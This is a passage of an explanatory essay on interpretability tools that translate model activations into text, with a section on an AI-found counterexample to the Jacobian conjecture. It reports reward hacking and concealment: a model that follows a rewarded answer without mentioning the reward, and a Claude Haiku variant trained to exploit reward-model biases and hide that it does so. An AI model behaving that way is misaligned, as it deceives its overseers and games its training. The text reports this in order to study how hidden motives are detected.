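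A better test is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of its activations to say that even numbers were penalised, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. It then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but not that it proves the model had a belief about rewards. The edit might have the same effect if the activation represented only a tendency towards one kind of output.

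The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Readers can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was considering this way. Looking only at claims about the text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

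In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the errors by using another model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones during the last 50 steps of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A describer can avoid mistakes by saying less, so checking only for falsehood may make a translation less informative.

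They also found that, with more training, the describers rebuilt activations more accurately but revealed less about the method behind a maths answer or when a book was written. This supports Šekrst and Geld's objection, because the reward kept rising while some useful content disappeared.

### What planted secrets can test

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know the correct answer, which they normally don't. The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers trained it on documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 biases of the reward models that score AI answers. For example, the reward models supposedly scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate. The developers then taught Claude to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

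Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why a model behaved oddly. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations sometimes discovered its motive without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the model's odd preferences to exploiting a scoring system. Descriptions of activations from a later layer also missed that idea, so the absence of a motive from the descriptions doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

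Li and colleagues' experiment shows a weakness in this success. The describer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the invented paper, and it may have supplied some of that knowledge itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a cleaner approach, which subtracts the original model's activations from those of the altered one and puts the difference into words. This recovered the secret word for most models in the guessing game, but it did less well than the best existing methods at detecting that narrow training had made a model misbehave more widely.

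Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that nobody had planted. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations apparently contained clues that it couldn't report when asked directly. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so a capable reader could find these clues without looking inside the model.

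The descriptions were less useful for identifying causes. When Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer that a misleading hint had marked as correct, the researchers tested whether the descriptions could show if the hint was responsible. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and a better describer didn't help. One possible reason is that activations record what the model is computing but contain little information about what it would have done without the hint. If so, even an accurate translation of the model's state would not tell a rejected loan applicant whether her postcode made the difference.

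Even with better describers, planted secrets can only test knowledge that researchers can name, such as "moon" or a liking for chocolate, because otherwise the researchers couldn't check the answers. A method that passes may still fail on knowledge that has no human name. The owner of the diamond has the same problem, since the reporter's training covers only cases that people can judge. AlphaZero's concepts were closer to knowledge without a human name, and the researchers tested them through play instead of descriptions.

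### A result that came before its explanation

In mathematics, people can check some of what an AI system finds before anyone understands it. The Jacobian conjecture, a recent example, concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture held that the whole map must then be reversible.

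In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample. It turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

first output = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second output = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

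The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. The map isn't reversible, because this output could have come from either input. Yet a longer but routine calculation confirms that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere.

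Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement, and checks in Lean, a similar program, appeared the same day. Confirming the result did not require trusting Fable or knowing how it had found the formulas.

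But the formulas did not show why they worked. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that the construction looked like "a massive miracle". For a typical map of this kind, the determinant would be a polynomial with about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point. In this map, all of these terms cancel, although a map of this degree has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust.

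Tao then explained most of the miracle through a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example,

(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

All three products equal (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). Any of the roots 1, 2 and 3 can belong to the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same output, and the map isn't reversible as a whole. But if the product changes slightly, its roots also move only slightly. A person who knows that the linear factor had the root 1 can tell which new root replaced it and recover both factors, so the map is reversible within a small region.

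The multiplication map has too many inputs and outputs to be a counterexample in three dimensions, so Tao restricted it to a carefully chosen slice. This slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and a change of coordinates gives essentially Fable's formulas.

This explanation isn't a translation of what happened inside Fable, which may have reached the formulas by an entirely different route. That hardly matters to mathematicians, who want to know why the conjecture is false. But the owner of the vault needs to find out whether the AI knows that a thief has tampered with the camera, and a better theory of diamonds wouldn't tell her that.

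Work may remain even after a result has been checked. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Columbia University mathematician Harris (2026) writes that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. Harris adds that both optimists and pessimists about AI worry that industry publicity distorts people's image of what mathematics is for.

The counterexample is not yet fully understood. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas but not why they have those coefficients. Tao's account explains more, but he can verify only by calculation that the slice is equivalent to ordinary space, and he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for the equivalence.
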